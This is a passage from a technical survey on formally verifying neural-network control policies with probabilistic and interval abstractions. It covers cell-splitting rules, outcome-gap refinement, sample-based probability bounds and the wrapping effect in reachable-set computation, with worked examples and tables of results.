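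Uⱼ = exp(uⱼ) / (exp(uⱼ) + Σ exp(lᵢ)).

The lower bound on an action's probability uses the lowest score for that action and the highest scores for the others. For example, if the score for braking lies between 1 and 2 and the score for coasting between 0 and 0.5, the policy brakes with a probability between 0.62 and 0.88, a spread of 0.26.

The 2022 paper has a different formula, with 1 − lᵢ in place of lᵢ for the other actions. The same formula appears in Bacci's doctoral thesis, *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021). It cannot be right, because if two actions both have a score of 0 throughout a cell, each has a probability of 0.5, but the formula gives an "upper bound" of 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. This may be only a misprint, but if the software contains the same mistake, the failure probabilities that Bacci and Parker report are not guaranteed to be upper bounds.

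Even the correct formula can give loose bounds, because the highest score for one action and the lowest score for another may occur in different states. Suppose the scores for braking and coasting rise together across a cell, braking from 1 to 2 and coasting from 0 to 1. The difference is always 1, so the policy brakes with a probability of 0.73 everywhere in the cell. The formula gives bounds of 0.50 and 0.88, so with φ = 0.33 the verifier would split the cell even though the policy doesn't vary within it. With two actions, the verifier could avoid this by maximising and minimising the difference between the scores, which is also linear and determines the probability exactly.

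### Choosing the cut

Mixed-integer programs are slow to solve, so the verifier first runs the policy on 1,000 random points in the cell. The range of probabilities in this sample can be narrower than the true range but never wider. If the sampled range is already wider than φ, the verifier splits the cell without calling the optimiser. Otherwise, the optimiser computes bounds on the probabilities, and the verifier keeps the cell whole only if the bounds are within φ of each other. This step is needed because keeping a cell whole based on samples alone would make the proof unsound.

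The samples also determine where to cut. The verifier considers the action whose probability varies most and tries each direction in the template, a fixed list of directions that the faces of a cell can point in. For rectangles, these are the directions of the axes, and octagons add the diagonals. For each direction, it sorts the points along that direction and tries every position for the cut, labelling the points on one side 1 and those on the other side 0. It then compares the labels yᵢ with the action's probabilities pᵢ at the N points using the binary cross-entropy

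H = −(1/N) Σ [ yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ) ].

This number is small if the points labelled 1 have high probabilities and the points labelled 0 have low ones. The verifier uses the direction and position that make it smallest.

Suppose there are only four points, ordered by distance from an obstacle, and the policy brakes at them with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. A cut after the first or third point gives H = 0.51, while a cut after the second gives 0.16. So the verifier cuts after the second point, which reduces the sampled spread from 0.8 to 0.1 on each side.

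A point fits the label 1 better than the label 0 exactly when its probability is above 0.5, so the cut tends to fall where the probability crosses 0.5. If the policy's probability of braking ranges only from, say, 0.05 to 0.45 within a cell, the best fit is to label every point 0, which puts the cut at the edge of the cell. To avoid this, Bacci rescales the sampled probabilities so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, which moves the crossing to the middle of the range, here 0.25. He also gives more weight to points with unusual probabilities, since otherwise a large group of similar points can determine the cut.

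Sometimes the best cut is still close to an edge of the cell, because the policy's boundary is curved and no direction in the template fits it. Such a cut produces a very thin slice and leaves the rest of the cell almost unchanged. To prevent this, Bacci and Parker set a minimum width for each slice, relative to the width of the cell in that direction.

The verifier splits a cell when the policy's action probabilities vary widely across it, which leaves the verifier uncertain about which probabilities apply. Bacci's thesis calls the method "entropy minimisation", but the entropy of a policy in a given state measures how unpredictable its choice is there, not how much the probabilities vary across the cell. A policy that goes left or right with probability 0.5 each throughout a cell has the highest entropy possible with two actions, but its spread is zero. Splitting the cell would gain nothing,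 because each half would have the same probabilities as the whole. If the probability of going left instead ranges from 0.05 to 0.95, the spread is 0.9 and splitting helps a great deal, even though the policy is almost certain of its choice at both ends. The method uses cross-entropy only to help place the cut.

### What a small spread guarantees

When the verifier solves the finished model, it uses the worst case for both the piece of a cell the system is in and the probabilities within each range, so the result is still an upper bound on the true failure probability.

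The verifier can also solve the model with the most favourable probabilities in each range, but Bacci and Parker point out that the result is not necessarily a lower bound. The calculation still uses the worst piece of every cell, so the result can exceed the true failure probability of a state in a safer piece. They suggest using the result only to guide refinement.

The threshold φ limits the error at one step, but a proof covers many steps, and the range for the probability of a whole path can widen as the path gets longer. Suppose a path has seven steps, and at each of them the policy takes the required action with a probability between 0.67 and 1. The range is 0.33 wide at each step, but the probability of the path can lie anywhere between 0.67⁷, which is 0.06, and 1, so its range is 0.94 wide. Bacci's thesis wrongly argues that the range after k steps is below φᵏ and so shrinks as the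 path gets longer. In this example, that bound would be 0.33⁷, which is only 0.0004. For small φ, the range can grow to nearly k times φ, so a longer horizon may need a smaller threshold to give the same precision.

The effect of wide ranges depends on the task. If every available action is safe, the worst case is also safe, so even very wide ranges don't worsen the failure bound. The final bound can therefore be much better or much worse than one would expect from φ alone.

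### Results on three control tasks

In 2022, Bacci and Parker tested the method on policies with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. In the cruise-control task, a car follows another that drives at a constant 28 m/s. The policy can speed up or slow down by 1 m/s², and it fails if its car reaches the one in front. The car starts 3 to 10 m behind, at a speed of 26 to 32 m/s. These are the results for seven steps:

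| Cell shape | φ | Cells | Time (minutes) | Upper bound on failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.5 | 3,981 | 64 | 0.17 |
| Rectangles | 0.33 | 11,334 | 176 | 0.040 |
| Octagons | 0.5 | 2,662 | 52 | 0.12 |
| Octagons | 0.33 | 7,609 | 152 | 0.031 |
| Fitted shapes | 0.5 | 2,809 | 48 | 0.16 |
| Fitted shapes | 0.33 | 6,710 | 113 | 0.038 |

For each shape, lowering φ from 0.5 to 0.33 made the run take two to three times as long and reduced the bound to about a quarter of its value. The policy was the same in every run, so most of the 0.17 bound in the first row came from the coarse abstraction rather than the policy's actual risk of failure. If the task required a failure probability below 0.05, the verifier would have proved the policy safe with every shape at φ = 0.33 and with none at φ = 0.5.

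Bacci and Parker sampled the policy and gave the fitted shapes sloping sides that match the slope of its decision boundaries. In one example cell, the verifier needed 25 fitted shapes, compared with 334 octagons or 450 rectangles. The advantage was much smaller over a full run. At φ = 0.33, verification with fitted shapes took about a quarter less time than with octagons and gave a slightly looser bound.

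The runs in the table left out an optional shortcut called a containment check. If a new cell lies entirely inside one the verifier has already visited, the check merges the two, so the verifier does not have to explore the new cell separately. The verifier then assumes that anything that can happen from the larger cell can also happen from the smaller one. With rectangles and φ = 0.5, this cut the time from 64 minutes to 29, but the bound rose from 0.17 to 0.62.

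Cell shape mattered more in the second task, in which the policy uses a paddle to keep a ball bouncing. Bacci and Parker set φ to 0.1 and checked 20 steps, starting the ball at a height between 5 and 9 with a vertical speed between −1 and 1. With the containment check, rectangles gave a failure bound of 0.63 and octagons gave 0.0, in about half an hour each. Without the check, the bound for rectangles fell to 0.006, but the run took 91 minutes. The policy was therefore safe, and the 0.63 was almost entirely a false alarm. When the ball started almost at rest, both shapes gave a bound of 0.0 within two minutes.

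The third task, balancing a pendulum, had three actions and strongly non-linear equations of motion. With rectangles and φ = 0.5, the verifier took about 70 minutes to prove that the failure probability over six steps was at most 0.057. It could not finish a seventh step within the three-hour limit, and with octagons it could not finish six.

Bacci attributes these timeouts to the number of pieces each cell produced and to the slow optimiser. He estimates that the quick bounds in the 2020 method processed cells orders of magnitude faster. Bacci and Parker had used that method to check seven steps of a deterministic pendulum policy in about 50 minutes, with a model of up to 225,000 states. For a pole balanced on a cart, which has four state variables, the check took about 30 minutes with a model of up to 75,000 states. Random policies are harder to verify, so the comparison does not isolate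 the optimiser's effect, but the six-step limit at φ = 0.5 shows how much computation precise probability ranges can require.

### When the policy's behaviour is a poor guide to danger

The main objection to the method is that the spread does not measure safety, so the verifier may split cells it could have left whole. For example, a slow car far from an obstacle can stop in time whether or not it brakes now. If the policy's probability of braking varies from 0.1 to 0.9 there, the verifier will divide the region into many equally safe pieces.

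Splitting by the policy's uncertainty may also leave dangerous cells whole. The cell in the braking-car example contains both cars that can stop and cars that are certain to crash. Suppose the policy brakes with probability 0.99 throughout the cell. The spread is zero, so the verifier will not split the cell for any value of φ. But the cell's failure bound has to cover its worst state, so the bound is 1, and the verifier treats any path that enters the cell as a certain crash.

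Bacci saw this happen in the bouncing-ball experiments. Some rectangles were so large that they contained most of the other states the ball visited. When one of them also contained an unsafe state, the failure bound rose sharply, but the verifier did not split the rectangle because its spread was within the threshold. He gives a similar explanation for the worst results in cruise control. With the containment check and φ = 0.33, fitted shapes gave a bound of 0.47, compared with 0.078 for octagons. The fitted cells tended to be large and absorbed many smaller ones, and if a large cell was unsafe, its failure probability carried back to everything that led into it.

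The containment check is partly responsible for the poor results. In both tasks, the same splitting rule gave a low bound when the verifier kept the cells separate, though verification took longer. The experiments therefore show that large unsplit cells are harmful when the verifier merges other cells into them, but they are weaker evidence that the spread is a bad criterion by itself.

Bacci suggests lowering φ, but this adds splits wherever the policy varies, including where the variation is harmless. It also would not help in the example of the car that brakes with a constant probability. His other proposal, which is more promising, adds a second rule that splits cells where the upper and lower bounds on the failure probability are far apart. The difference between these bounds is called the outcome gap.

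Bacci and Parker's 2020 method already used the failure bound in a simpler way. After building the model, they split the start cells whose bound was too high and rebuilt the part of the model that followed from them. On the pendulum, 50 rounds of this revealed safe regions that the first abstraction had missed. Splitting only the start cells still makes later cells smaller, because fewer states feed into them, but it cannot target a problem that arises partway along a path.

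There are still good reasons to use the spread. The verifier can compute it from the network alone, before it has a model for calculating failure probabilities. The verifier also has to limit the ranges somehow. If every action could have any probability from 0 to 1, the worst case would be taking the most dangerous action at every step, and a proof would be possible only if no sequence of actions led to failure. The spread therefore seems more useful as one of two criteria than as the only one.

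### Later methods for random policies

Few researchers have followed up this work. In 2026, Vinzent and colleagues described research on verifying probabilistic behaviour as scarce. For policies that choose their actions at random, they cited only Bacci and Parker's method and one successor. Both are limited to a finite number of steps in deterministic environments.

That successor avoids having to bound a network over a cell. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training*, train the policy on abstract states, as Trainify does, and call these states "decision units". The policy gives all the exact states in a unit the same action probabilities, so the spread is zero from the start. The verifier can therefore build an ordinary Markov decision process, with exact probabilities instead of ranges.

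Yang and colleagues also reuse abstract states, based on the decision units, to slow the growth of the model. Bacci and Parker's containment check addresses the same problem. In experiments, Yang and colleagues' method gave tighter upper bounds on the failure probability than the previous best method, over longer horizons and with less computation.

Like Trainify, the method does not help with a policy that already exists. The main objection to the spread also still applies, because a decision unit can have a single set of action probabilities and contain both safe and unsafe states. The units therefore have to be small enough near the border between safe and unsafe states.

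A verifier does not need cells when the system has a finite number of states. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) presents a method that combines a trained policy with a model of its environment into a single Markov chain, in which every transition has a known probability. The method needs no mixed-integer programs and works with any network architecture, as long as the policy has no memory. However, the chain has to include every state the policy can reach, so the method cannot be applied directly to a continuous range of start states like the one in the cruise-control task.

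Policies with memory are harder to abstract because their action probabilities also depend on earlier observations. Recurrent neural networks store this information in a list of numbers called the hidden state, and a sound abstraction would have to group hidden states too. Marzari and Marchesini (2026) argue in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that existing ways of grouping them are often too coarse to give a conclusive result. Their tool, RNN-ProVe, runs the policy to sample the hidden states that actually occur and estimates how likely undesired behaviour is, with a statistical limit on the error. They applied it to single agents and to teams of cooperating agents.

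"Probabilistic verification" can thus mean two things. In their survey, Marzari and colleagues separate formal methods from probabilistic ones. Bacci and Parker's method concerns a probability, but it is formal in this sense because it proves an upper bound that covers every start state. RNN-ProVe is probabilistic because it gives an estimate, with a small chance that the true probability lies outside the stated margin of error. It can handle policies that the formal methods cannot.

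## How does splitting by uncertainty about the outcome work?

Bacci's proposal to split cells with a large outcome gap handles both cases that are a problem for the probability spread. Far from any obstacle, the upper and lower bounds on the failure probability are both 0, so the verifier doesn't split cells there, however much the policy varies. In the braking-car cell, the upper bound is 1 and the lower bound is close to 0, so the verifier splits the cell even if the policy is the same throughout.

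### Computing both bounds

Let P(c) be the set of transition probabilities that the abstraction allows from cell c. The bounds are valid only if P(c) includes the true probabilities for every state in c. It helps if no cell mixes safe and unsafe states. Badings and colleagues ensure this by adding grid lines along the edges of the unsafe regions.

The recursion in *Beyond Interval MDPs* is for the probability of success. For the probability of failing within k steps, the upper bound U and the lower bound L are

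U₀(c) = L₀(c) = 1 if c is unsafe, and 0 otherwise,

Uₖ(c) = the maximum, over all p in P(c), of Σ p(c′) Uₖ₋₁(c′),

Lₖ(c) = the minimum, over all p in P(c), of Σ p(c′) Lₖ₋₁(c′),

where the sums cover all cells c′ and unsafe cells keep the value 1. This is robust value iteration. Unlike the most favourable value in Bacci and Parker's method, L is a true lower bound, because the minimum covers every state in the cell as well as every probability in the ranges.

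For example, a drone is coming in to land in gusty wind. From cell A, it drifts off to one side (cell C) with a probability between 0.05 and 0.25, and otherwise it lines up with the landing pad (cell B). From B it crashes with a probability between 0.01 and 0.02, and from C with a probability between 0.2 and 0.5. Otherwise it lands. After one step of the recursion, B and C have these ranges as their bounds, and A still has 0 for both. The second step gives

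U₂(A) = 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.14,

L₂(A) = 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0195.

The maximum is still easy to find with more than two successors. Badings and colleagues first give each successor the lowest probability in its range. They then assign the remaining probability, starting with the successor that has the worst prospects and raising each one to its upper limit before moving to the next.

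For an unlimited number of steps, the verifier repeats the recursion until the values barely change. The failure probabilities rise from 0, so an upper bound would still be too low if the verifier stopped early. Badings and colleagues avoid this by computing a lower bound on the probability of success. That bound also rises from 0, so stopping early only makes the guarantee weaker.

### Choosing which cells to split

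If the failure probability must not exceed p_safe, the bounds sort the cells into those with

- U(c) ≤ p_safe, which are proved safe,
- L(c) > p_safe, which are proved unsafe, and
- L(c) ≤ p_safe < U(c), which are undecided.

The simplest rule is to split the undecided cells that the closed loop can reach. If the user wants an estimate and has no threshold, the verifier can split cells whose outcome gap exceeds a tolerance ε. A verdict of "unsafe" applies to every state in the cell, so the verifier doesn't have to replay a counterexample to confirm it.

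With a threshold of 0.1, the drone's cells get one verdict each:

| Cell | Lower bound | Upper bound | Outcome gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (approach) | 0.0195 | 0.14 | 0.1205 | undecided |
| B (lined up) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | proved safe |
| C (off to one side) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | proved unsafe |

The simple rule splits A. Suppose the drone drifts off with a probability between 0.05 and 0.15 in one half of A, and between 0.15 and 0.25 in the other. The first half then has an upper bound of 0.092, so it is safe, but the other half still has an upper bound of 0.14.

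Splitting C might have been better, even though the verifier has already reached a verdict on it. If the drone only drifts into a part of C where it crashes with a probability of at most 0.3, the upper bound for A falls to 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.09, and all of A is safe. So the verifier has to account for how each cell affects the others.

In *Influence and Variance of a Markov Chain*, Munos and Moore (1999) worked on this problem in optimal control, where the aim is to find a good controller. They used variable-resolution discretization, which puts small cells where detail matters and large ones elsewhere, and split cells according to two measures. "Influence" measures how much a change at one state affects the values of other states, and "variance" measures how much the total future reward differs between runs. They tried this on a hill-climbing car problem with two state variables,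 and on space-shuttle and aeroplane problems with four.

Variance is less useful for a proof. A policy that fails from every state in a cell with a probability of exactly 0.5 has very variable outcomes, but the bounds already coincide and splitting gains nothing. Influence carries over well, however. Let p_U and p_L be the transition probabilities that give a cell its upper and lower bounds. The part of the gap that arises in the cell itself is

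own(c) = Σ [p_U(c′) − p_L(c′)] L(c′),

and it inherits the rest from its successors. Multiplying own(c) by the expected number of visits to c in the worst case gives the cell's contribution to the gap at the start:

| Cell | Gap arising in the cell | Expected visits from A | Contribution to the gap at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.038 | 1 | 0.038 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.0075 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.075 |

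The contributions add up to A's outcome gap of 0.1205, and C accounts for 62% of it. A verifier that split the cell with the largest contribution would split C first.

All these rules work poorly unless the initial bounds are informative. On a very coarse grid, most cells may have a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1, so the gaps are little help in deciding where to split. The verifier also has to solve the whole model again after each round of splitting.

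### Game-based refinement

Some models include several possible behaviours of the environment without assigning them probabilities. For example, the weather might be calm or gusty. The verifier must then account for both this choice and the uncertainty about which state in the cell the system is in.

Suppose a cell contains two states, x and y. In calm weather, the policy fails with probability 0.1 from x and 0.2 from y. In gusty weather, these probabilities rise to 0.3 and 0.4, which are the correct bounds for the cell if the verifier assumes the worst weather. A model that treats the weather and the state as a single choice gives bounds of 0.1 and 0.4. With a threshold of 0.2, the cell is unsafe, but this model leaves it undecided.

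Game-based abstraction separates two kinds of choice by giving each to a different player. One player makes the choices that the original model leaves open, and the other chooses the state within the cell. According to *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020), solving the game gives lower and upper bounds on both the smallest and the largest probability that the original model allows. Storm starts with a partition based on the property it is checking, then repeatedly solves the game and splits cells until the bounds are close enough. If the original model leaves no choices open, the game has only the player who chooses the state.

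*MeGARA* (2014) has an exact rule for which cells to split. It is for Markov automata, models that combine open choices with random outcomes and random delays. The upper and lower bounds each come with a strategy, which is a list of the choices that produce that bound. If the bounds differ, the strategies must differ in at least one cell. The verifier therefore picks cells that

- the system can reach from the start under at least one of the two strategies,
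- have different choices in the two strategies, and
- have bounds more than ε apart.

Such a rule would select A and C in the drone example with ε = 0.05. It would leave a cell whole if the entire gap came from its successors, because the choices in that cell would be the same. If the drone drifted off with a probability of exactly 0.25 everywhere in A, the gap at A would still be 0.0825, but only splitting B or C could reduce it. The rule doesn't provide a simple way to divide the cells it selects. According to *MeGARA*, an obvious method can create many new cells that don't matter for the result.

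*Abstraction-Refinement for Hierarchical Probabilistic Models* (Junges and Spaan, 2022) uses the same approach for programs that repeatedly call similar subroutines. In its example, a program sends three tokens over a channel whose quality changes, and the task is to find the average time this takes. Treating all channel qualities as one group gives bounds of 7.68 and 18.75. Splitting them into a low group and a high group narrows the bounds to 10.12 and 14.25, and the exact answer is about 12.3. When there are many subroutines, the method can first analyse those whose exact values would help most.

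### Adaptive gridding with an error bound

A verifier can also work out how large the error might be before it solves the model. *FAUST²* (Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani, Gevaerts and Abate, 2014) presents a tool that does this, based on a method that Soudjani and Abate published in 2013. The tool picks one point in each cell and uses that point's transition probabilities for the whole cell, which gives an ordinary Markov chain with exact probabilities. It then adds a margin for the error from ignoring the other points.

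The margin depends on how smoothly the system behaves. Let h(i, j) limit how fast the probability density of landing at a point in cell j can change as the current state moves within cell i. If δᵢ is the diameter of cell i and N is the number of steps, then

|true probability − computed probability| ≤ the maximum over all cells i of γᵢδᵢ, where γᵢ = N Σⱼ h(i, j) · volume(j).

The tool starts with large cells and splits those where γᵢδᵢ is high, until every γᵢδᵢ is below a limit the user sets. If the limit is 0.01, a cell with γᵢ = 2 needs a diameter δᵢ below 0.005, while a cell with γᵢ = 0.2 only needs one below 0.05. If the final error is E, the true probability lies within E of the computed one, so the outcome gap is at most 2E.

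Unlike the other methods in this section, this one guarantees that refinement will reach any chosen precision. The values γᵢ are bounded, so the error shrinks to zero with the size of the cells. However, the rule does not take the verdict into account. Every cell in the safe region has to meet the limit, including cells that the system never reaches or that are obviously safe.

The smoothness condition is also a problem for trained policies. If a policy switches abruptly from braking to coasting, the density of the next state jumps at the switch, and no finite h(i, j) exists there. A softmax policy changes continuously, but where it changes quickly, h(i, j) is large and the cells must be very small. If the environment has no random noise, the next state has no density. Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and colleagues left discontinuous systems for future work.

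*StocHy* (2019) extends adaptive gridding to IMDPs. It computes an error for each cell of a coarse grid and uses these errors to decide where to refine.

### When finer cells give a worse bound

As Gracia and Lahijanian warned, finer cells can loosen the bounds. *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and Petri, 2026) gives an example for stochastic automata, which model systems with random timers, such as machines that break down and are repaired.

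In their example, timer x runs out at a uniformly random time between 3 and 4, and timer y at a uniformly random time between 0 and 4. The probability that x runs out first is 1/8, because y runs out after 3 with probability 1/4, and in that case x runs out first half the time. The abstraction divides y's range into intervals and assumes the worst about the exact time within each one. With the intervals 0–2 and 2–4, x can run out first only if y falls in the second, so the upper bound is 1/2. With the intervals 0–1, 1–3 and 3–4, none of which is longer than the earlier ones, x can run out first if y falls in either of the last two, so the bound rises to 3/4.

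Unlike the interval 3–4, the interval 1–3 touches x's range only at the point 3. But the effect does not depend on this coincidence. Moving the cuts to 1.1 and 3.1 gives a bound of 0.725, which is still worse than 1/2.

The finer partition dropped the old cut at 2. D'Argenio and colleagues suspect that bounds would never get worse if the verifier kept all its old cuts, but they have not proved this. They also expect the error to vanish as the intervals shrink. Smaller intervals helped in their experiments. For one automaton whose true maximum probability is 0.75, the bound fell from 0.775 to 0.755 when they cut the probability of each interval to a fifth, and the model grew from 3,589 states to 82,657.

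For IMDPs, keeping the old cuts is not enough. *Beyond Interval MDPs* has an example with six cells in a row and a disturbance that falls into one of five equally likely ranges. The first range takes the system to cell 1 or 2, the second to cell 2 or 3, and so on up to the fifth, which takes it to cell 5 or 6. Only cells 5 and 6 are safe. If the verifier treats them as one cell, its lower bound on the probability of reaching that cell is 0.2, so its upper bound on the failure probability is 0.8.

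The verifier then splits that cell into cells 5 and 6. No disturbance range is certain to lead to either one, so the lower limit for each is 0. The upper limits for cells 1, 2 and 3 are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, which sum to 1, so the worst case can assign all the probability to those three cells. The bound on the failure probability therefore rises from 0.8 to 1, even though the verifier has changed nothing except the split.

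A bound for a cell holds for every state in it, so the verifier can keep the old bounds for both halves of a split cell until it finds better ones. This simple remedy prevents the reported result from getting worse, but a split can still waste time.

### When the ranges come from samples

If the verifier has to learn the transition probabilities from data, a split has another cost. Suppose it has n independent samples from a cell and estimates a probability p as the fraction p̂ of samples that lead to some other cell. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

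Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

If the range has to be correct with probability at least 1 − β, it must therefore extend

ε = √( ln(2/β) / (2n) )

to either side of the estimate. Halving a cell leaves each half with about n/2 samples, which makes ε about 41% larger.

For example, suppose there are 10,000 samples spread evenly over a line of length 1, and β = 0.001. Suppose also that the true probability can change by at most w across a cell of width w. The verifier then has to allow for both errors:

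| Cells | Samples per cell | Sampling error | Variation within a cell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,500 | 0.039 | 0.250 | 0.289 |
| 20 | 500 | 0.087 | 0.050 | 0.137 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.195 | 0.010 | 0.205 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.617 | 0.001 | 0.618 |

About 20 cells are best here, and with 1,000 cells the ranges are almost useless.

Badings and colleagues avoid this by drawing new samples from a simulator for each cell and action. A split then leaves the ranges as narrow as before, but it requires more simulation and a simulator that can start from any chosen state.

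In *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025) share one set of samples among all cells. They assume that the next state is a fixed function of the current state and action, plus random noise that has the same distribution everywhere. A noise sample from one part of the state space is therefore valid in every other part, so splitting a cell does not reduce the number of samples available for each smaller cell. The method does not apply if the noise depends on the state, as it would if a car skidded more at high speed.

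Splitting still widens the ranges slightly in their method, because all the ranges must be correct at the same time. If each is wrong with probability at most β, the chance that any is wrong is at most β times the number of ranges, which can be as high as the number of actions times the square of the number of cells. Nazeri and colleagues define one action per cell, so doubling the number of cells makes this limit eight times as large. They used β = 0.0000001. By Hoeffding's inequality, dividing β by eight to compensate widens the ranges by 6%, whereas losing half the samples would widen them by 41%.

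A third possibility is to share samples between neighbouring cells. Badings and colleagues assume a limit on how far nearby states can drift apart in one step, and use it to extend each sample to the whole cell. The same reasoning would let both halves of a split cell keep all the old samples, though their tool uses only samples from the cell itself. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, a survey by Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), lists statistics and smoothness limits of this kind as separate sources of guarantees. The verifier would need both to share samples.

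Splitting can also cause trouble by increasing the number of cells that a transition might reach. Both tools use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is narrower than Hoeffding's for rare events. If none of 10,000 samples reaches a cell, the upper limit on the probability of reaching it is 0.00076 with β = 0.001. But with about 1,300 such cells, the limits add up to 1, and in the worst case the system can then move to cells that no sample reached. Badings and colleagues therefore use a small first batch of samples to decide which cells are plausible successors. They compute the probability ranges from a second, independent batch and count any transition outside the plausible cells as a failure.

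The second batch has to be independent because a choice based on the data can invalidate the confidence level. The same applies to refinement, because a verifier that uses one set of samples both to choose its splits and to compute the new ranges may favour splits for which the samples happen to be misleading.

### Tightening the bounds without splitting

Sometimes the verifier can narrow the outcome gap with the cells it already has. *Probabilistic Abstractions with Arbitrary Domains* (2011) gives an example of a program with a loop. The first analysis extrapolated from the first passes through the loop and put the largest probability of reaching the goal between 0.01 and 1. Extrapolating one pass later brought both bounds to 0.01.

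In the six-cell example, the verifier used an IMDP and lost the information that cells 5 and 6 together receive a probability of at least 0.2. It can keep such information by storing limits for groups of cells as well as for single cells. *Beyond Interval MDPs* calls the result a multi-interval MDP. The user can choose the groups, which may overlap. However, the verifier has to solve a linear program for each cell and action at every step of the recursion.

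The same paper also proposes set-valued MDPs, which are both tighter and easier to solve. The verifier divides the possible disturbances into pieces d with known probabilities P(d). For each piece, it finds the set of cells that the system might reach from c, and assumes the worst cell in that set:

Uₖ(c) = Σ P(d) × the maximum of Uₖ₋₁(c′) over all cells c′ that d can lead to.

In the six-cell example, the fifth disturbance range leads only to safe cells, so the bound stays at 0.8 after the split. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, for the same cells and disturbance pieces, set-valued MDPs never give looser bounds than multi-interval MDPs or ordinary IMDPs.

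The average outcome gap was compared on three systems. The first two were simple vehicles for which the tool designed a controller. The third was a four-room heating system with a fixed controller, so that test is the closest of the three to verifying a trained policy.

| System | Cells | IMDP | Multi-interval | Set-valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, 2 state variables | 901 | 0.156 | 0.099 | 0.083 |
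| Vehicle, 3 state variables | 27,001 | 0.885 | 0.740 | 0.558 |
| Heating, 4 state variables | 20,737 | 0.150 | 0.102 | 0.021 |

For the heating system, the set-valued model took about 7 minutes in total, compared with 2 minutes for the IMDP and two and a half hours for the multi-interval model.

On the first vehicle, using a better model reduced the average gap more than using smaller cells. The set-valued model had an average gap of 0.033 with 2,026 cells and took less than 2 minutes, while the IMDP still had a gap of 0.048 with 5,626 cells and took 19 minutes. Going from 2,026 cells to 3,601 did not improve the IMDP's average gap. On the second vehicle, dividing the disturbances into 101 pieces instead of 37, with the same cells, reduced the gap from 0.558 to 0.260 for the set-valued model and from 0.885 to 0.497 for the IMDP.

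These models require a known disturbance distribution. Badings and colleagues added limits for groups of cells to an IMDP learned from samples. With 100,000 samples for each cell and action, this raised the guaranteed probability of success from 0 to 0.738 on a one-variable temperature problem and from 0.622 to 0.743 on a pendulum with Gaussian noise. On most of the other problems, the guarantee improved by a few percent or less. In a few cases it fell slightly, because the extra limits also have to be correct, which makes every range a little wider.

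## How are reachable sets partitioned adaptively?

The methods in the previous sections build a finite model out of cells and then search it. A verifier can instead compute reachable sets without such a model, as König and colleagues did for decision trees. It draws a box around the start states and propagates the box through the policy and the environment one time step at a time. If the result is a false alarm, the verifier can cut the box into smaller pieces and follow each separately.

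This approach checks whether failure is possible but doesn't give its probability. The policies in the experiments below output a continuous command, such as a steering rate, instead of choosing from a list of actions. Many learned by imitating a slower planning algorithm instead of by trial and error, but the training method doesn't affect the verification.

### Pushing a box through the closed loop

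*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes the basic step. The exact set of next states is usually too hard to compute, so the verifier computes a larger set Ŝᵢ₊₁ that is certain to contain it:

Ŝᵢ₊₁ ⊇ { E(s, π(s)) : s in Ŝᵢ }.

The simplest way is to find the range of commands the policy can give in the box, then work out where any command in that range could lead. This ignores the link between state and command. Suppose a robot is x metres from its target, with x between 0 and 1, and the policy always moves it half the distance, 0.5x. The robot ends up between 0 and 0.5 m from the target. But if the verifier uses only the range of moves, 0 to 0.5 m, it has to allow for a robot that starts at the target and overshoots by 0.5 m, and for one that starts 1 m away and doesn't move. The  range it computes is therefore −0.5 to 1 m.

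Linear bounds preserve most of the link between the state and the network's output. The CROWN algorithm finds two linear functions of the state, one below the network's output everywhere in the box and one above it. If the move lies between 0.5x − 0.05 and 0.5x + 0.05, the robot ends up between −0.05 and 0.55 m from the target, which is close to the true range. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) note in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* that these bounds get tighter as the box gets smaller. For a single state, they equal the network's output.

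### The wrapping effect

A box around a set usually contains states outside the set. The next step carries these extra states forward and the new box adds more, which is called the wrapping effect. According to *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022), the boxes may grow exponentially with the number of steps even when the true set stays small.

*Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) gives a classic example, in which a system carries a square of width 0.1 around a circle and turns it on the way. The square never changes its size or shape. However, if the verifier draws an upright box around a square that has turned by an angle θ, the width of the box is the width of the square times

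|cos θ| + |sin θ|.

For a turn of 45 degrees, this factor is √2, or about 1.41. Eight such turns make a full circle, and if the verifier draws a new box after each of them, the widths are

0.1 → 0.14 → 0.2 → 0.28 → 0.4 → 0.57 → 0.8 → 1.13 → 1.6.

The real square is back where it started. The box is 16 times as wide and has 256 times the area.

Shorter time steps make this worse. With 360 turns of one degree, the box ends up about 480 times as wide as the square. With four turns of 90 degrees it doesn't grow at all, because the square is upright again after each turn. So the error depends on both how the system moves and how often the verifier draws a new box.

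The boxes can grow even when every trajectory converges. If each 45-degree turn also shrinks the square's width by 10%, then after a full circle the square has 43% of its original width, but the box is almost seven times as wide as at the start.

Starting with smaller boxes reduces the error. Suppose the verifier cuts the original square into equal pieces and follows each piece around the circle in eight turns:

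| Pieces | Final width of each piece's box | Final width of all boxes together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 16 (4 × 4) | 0.4 | 0.475 |
| 256 (16 × 16) | 0.1 | 0.194 |

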